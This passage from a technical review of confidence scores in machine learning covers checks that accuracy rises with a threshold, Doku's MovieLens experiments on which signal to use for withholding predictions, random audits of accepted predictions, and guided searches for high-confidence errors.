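Accuracy never falls as t rises if and only if C2 holds. The accuracy of predictions with confidence above a is a weighted average of the accuracy between a and b and the accuracy above b. Raising t from a to b therefore lowers accuracy exactly when the predictions between a and b are more accurate than those above b. C1 implies C2. To check C2, an analyst sorts labelled predictions into zones of confidence and looks for a zone with higher accuracy than the predictions above it.

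The check works for any single score, including a risk estimate that combines confidence with variance. It revealed a fault in one of Doku's own systems, a hand-tuned score for predicting purchases that put shoppers into three tiers. Shoppers in the low tier bought more often than those in the middle tier, 9.3% against 6.9%. A logistic regression on the same information removed the inversion.

A rule can pass the check and still not be good enough to use. On hospital records, Doku found no inversions, but a threshold of 0.4 gave an accuracy of only 64%. A system that has passed can also stop meeting C1 if the base rate changes. In the example above, a "synthetic" label at 0.95 is right 16% of the time, while a "genuine" label at 0.90 is right 99.9%.

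Doku attributes failures to two kinds of uncertainty. Structural uncertainty comes from missing data, such as when a new user has rated few films. Contextual uncertainty comes from circumstances that the model's inputs don't include, such as a change in that user's taste. The number of past ratings measures the first kind but is a poor measure of the second, because a user with 500 old ratings may have changed the most.

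The main test of this idea uses MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings. Doku trained on earlier ratings, predicted later ones, and withheld the least certain predictions in steps of 5%, up to 25%. The root-mean-square error, measured in stars, should fall at every step.

| Signal for withholding predictions | Error, none withheld | Error, 10% withheld | Error, 25% withheld | Steps at which error rose |
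|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 | 3 of 5 |
| Number of past ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 | 3 of 5 |
| Recency of ratings | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 | 2 of 5 |
| Disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 | 1 of 5 |
| Number and recency, logistic regression | 1.027 | 1.035 | 1.043 | 4 of 5 |

Using the number of past ratings to choose which predictions to withhold was worse than choosing at random. The error was higher with a quarter of the predictions withheld than with none withheld. Counting the steps hides this difference and makes the two methods look equally bad. The number of past ratings worked almost perfectly when the test instead involved users or films without any past ratings.

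The last row shows that combining the number of ratings with recency did more harm than using either alone. Doku attributes this to the counts, which make a prediction look safe even when the user's taste has changed. Updating the thresholds on the most recent 5,000 ratings didn't help either, because new thresholds don't correct a wrong ranking.

Doku advises matching the signal to the dominant kind of uncertainty, using counts for missing data and disagreement or recency for change over time. This is sensible, but the evidence on change over time comes from one dataset, as Doku acknowledges, and the differences in error are small. It can also be hard to know in advance which kind of uncertainty dominates, so recent labelled cases are a better guide to choosing a signal than the presumed kind of uncertainty.

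### Random audits of accepted predictions

After deployment, most organisations get labels only for the cases that people review. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the usual arrangement, in which a person checks whether a photograph shows a cat if the model's prediction has low confidence, but not if it has high confidence. The organisation then gets no labels that would reveal high-confidence errors.

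Suppose a detector handles 10,000 images a week. Reviewers check the 1,000 it flags and find that 200 are mislabeled. Of the 9,000 it accepts, 90 are mislabeled, or 1%. Then a new generator appears, and each week the detector accepts 270 of its images as genuine, with high confidence and low variance. These replace images that the detector used to label correctly, so the error rate among accepted images rises to 4%. The reviewers still see 1,000 flagged images with 200 errors, so their records show no change.

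A random audit of accepted images would reveal the problem. In a sample of 300, the newsroom should expect about 3 errors before the new generator appears and about 12 afterwards. If it investigates whenever an audit finds 8 or more errors, it will raise a false alarm about 1% of the time and catch this change about 90% of the time. If an audit of 300 images finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1% by the 3/n rule.

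Auditors can sample some groups of accepted images at a higher rate than others if they weight each group's error rate by its size. Suppose 8,000 of the 9,000 accepted images have low variance and 1,000 lie just below the cut-off, and an audit of equal numbers from each group finds error rates of 1% and 10%. The overall rate is (80 + 100)/9,000 = 2%, whereas a simple average of the two rates would give 5.5%.

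Statistical corrections can replace only some of this work. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates how a model will perform in a new setting when past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. On intensive-care records, its method tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected for only the change of setting or only the missing outcomes. Such corrections use labelled cases to stand in for similar unlabelled ones. If a rule never sends confident, low-variance images to review, no similar labelled cases exist, and only an audit can supply them.

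The audited cases can also show whether the second estimate still works. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* recommends tracking the average uncertainty and its error-detection AUROC on a small labelled subset. If a rule uses two signals, auditors should also compare errors among predictions with equal confidence.

### Searching for unknown unknowns

Random audits measure the error rate, but they find rare failures slowly. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the filter is right about 95% of pages of each kind, a random sample of 20,000 pages would contain about 20 with hate speech, and the filter would miss about one. Checking the pages the filter is least sure about finds more errors, but these are "known unknowns", where the model's confidence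 is already low. It does not find the "unknown unknowns", which are errors made with high confidence.

Attenberg and colleagues paid workers to submit web addresses that they thought a hate-speech filter would misclassify. Workers earned up to 50 cents for each error they found, and more confident errors earned more. In early versions, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had blocked, because these were easier to find, so the researchers set a separate task for missed hate speech. In the final version, 27% of the submissions were errors, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over all levels of confidence. For a filter of adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the model had classed as harmless with nearly complete confidence.

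Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, let an algorithm choose what people check:

1. Collect the predictions of one important category with confidence above 0.65.
2. Group them by similar features and similar confidence, with a short description of each group.
3. Ask a person to label one case from each group.
4. Keep choosing cases from the group with the best record of errors so far, plus a bonus for groups with few checks.

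One test used a classifier trained on black dogs and on cats of other colours, which confidently called white dogs cats. A search for such errors soon concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and spent little effort on white cats. When limited to checking 20% of the cases, the search did better than checking cases at random, the least confident cases, or the images furthest from the training data. But it assumes that errors cluster in certain kinds of input and that the available features can tell those kinds apart. If errors are scattered, it can do no better than chance.

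A confidence of 0.65 is also a low bar, since a calibrated model is wrong on 35% of such predictions. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, therefore judge a search by the ratio

errors found / Σ (1 − confidence)

where the sum covers all the cases checked. If 100 cases at 0.90 confidence contain 15 errors, the ratio is 15/10 = 1.5. Their search looks for images whose label flips after an unusually small change to the pixels, compared with other images of similar confidence. That makes it a second estimate in the sense used here, and they report that it found errors at a higher rate than the model's confidence implied.

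However, a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a search is better than random selection. At a base rate of 1%, "synthetic" labels at 0.95 confidence are wrong 84% of the time, so picking them at random gives a ratio of about 17. A search should therefore be compared with a random sample at the same confidence. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) criticises an earlier measure for a different problem, which is that checking the most uncertain cases scored best even though the purpose was to find confident errors.

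Errors found by a guided search cannot be used to estimate the overall error rate, because the search goes where errors are common. The search can reveal a kind of failure, but measuring how often it occurs takes a random audit. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that once a search has found a bad group, engineers could stop the model from deciding cases in that group. For example, the newsroom could send every image with traces of the new generator to a reviewer. This new rule would need its own test on images that were not used in the search.
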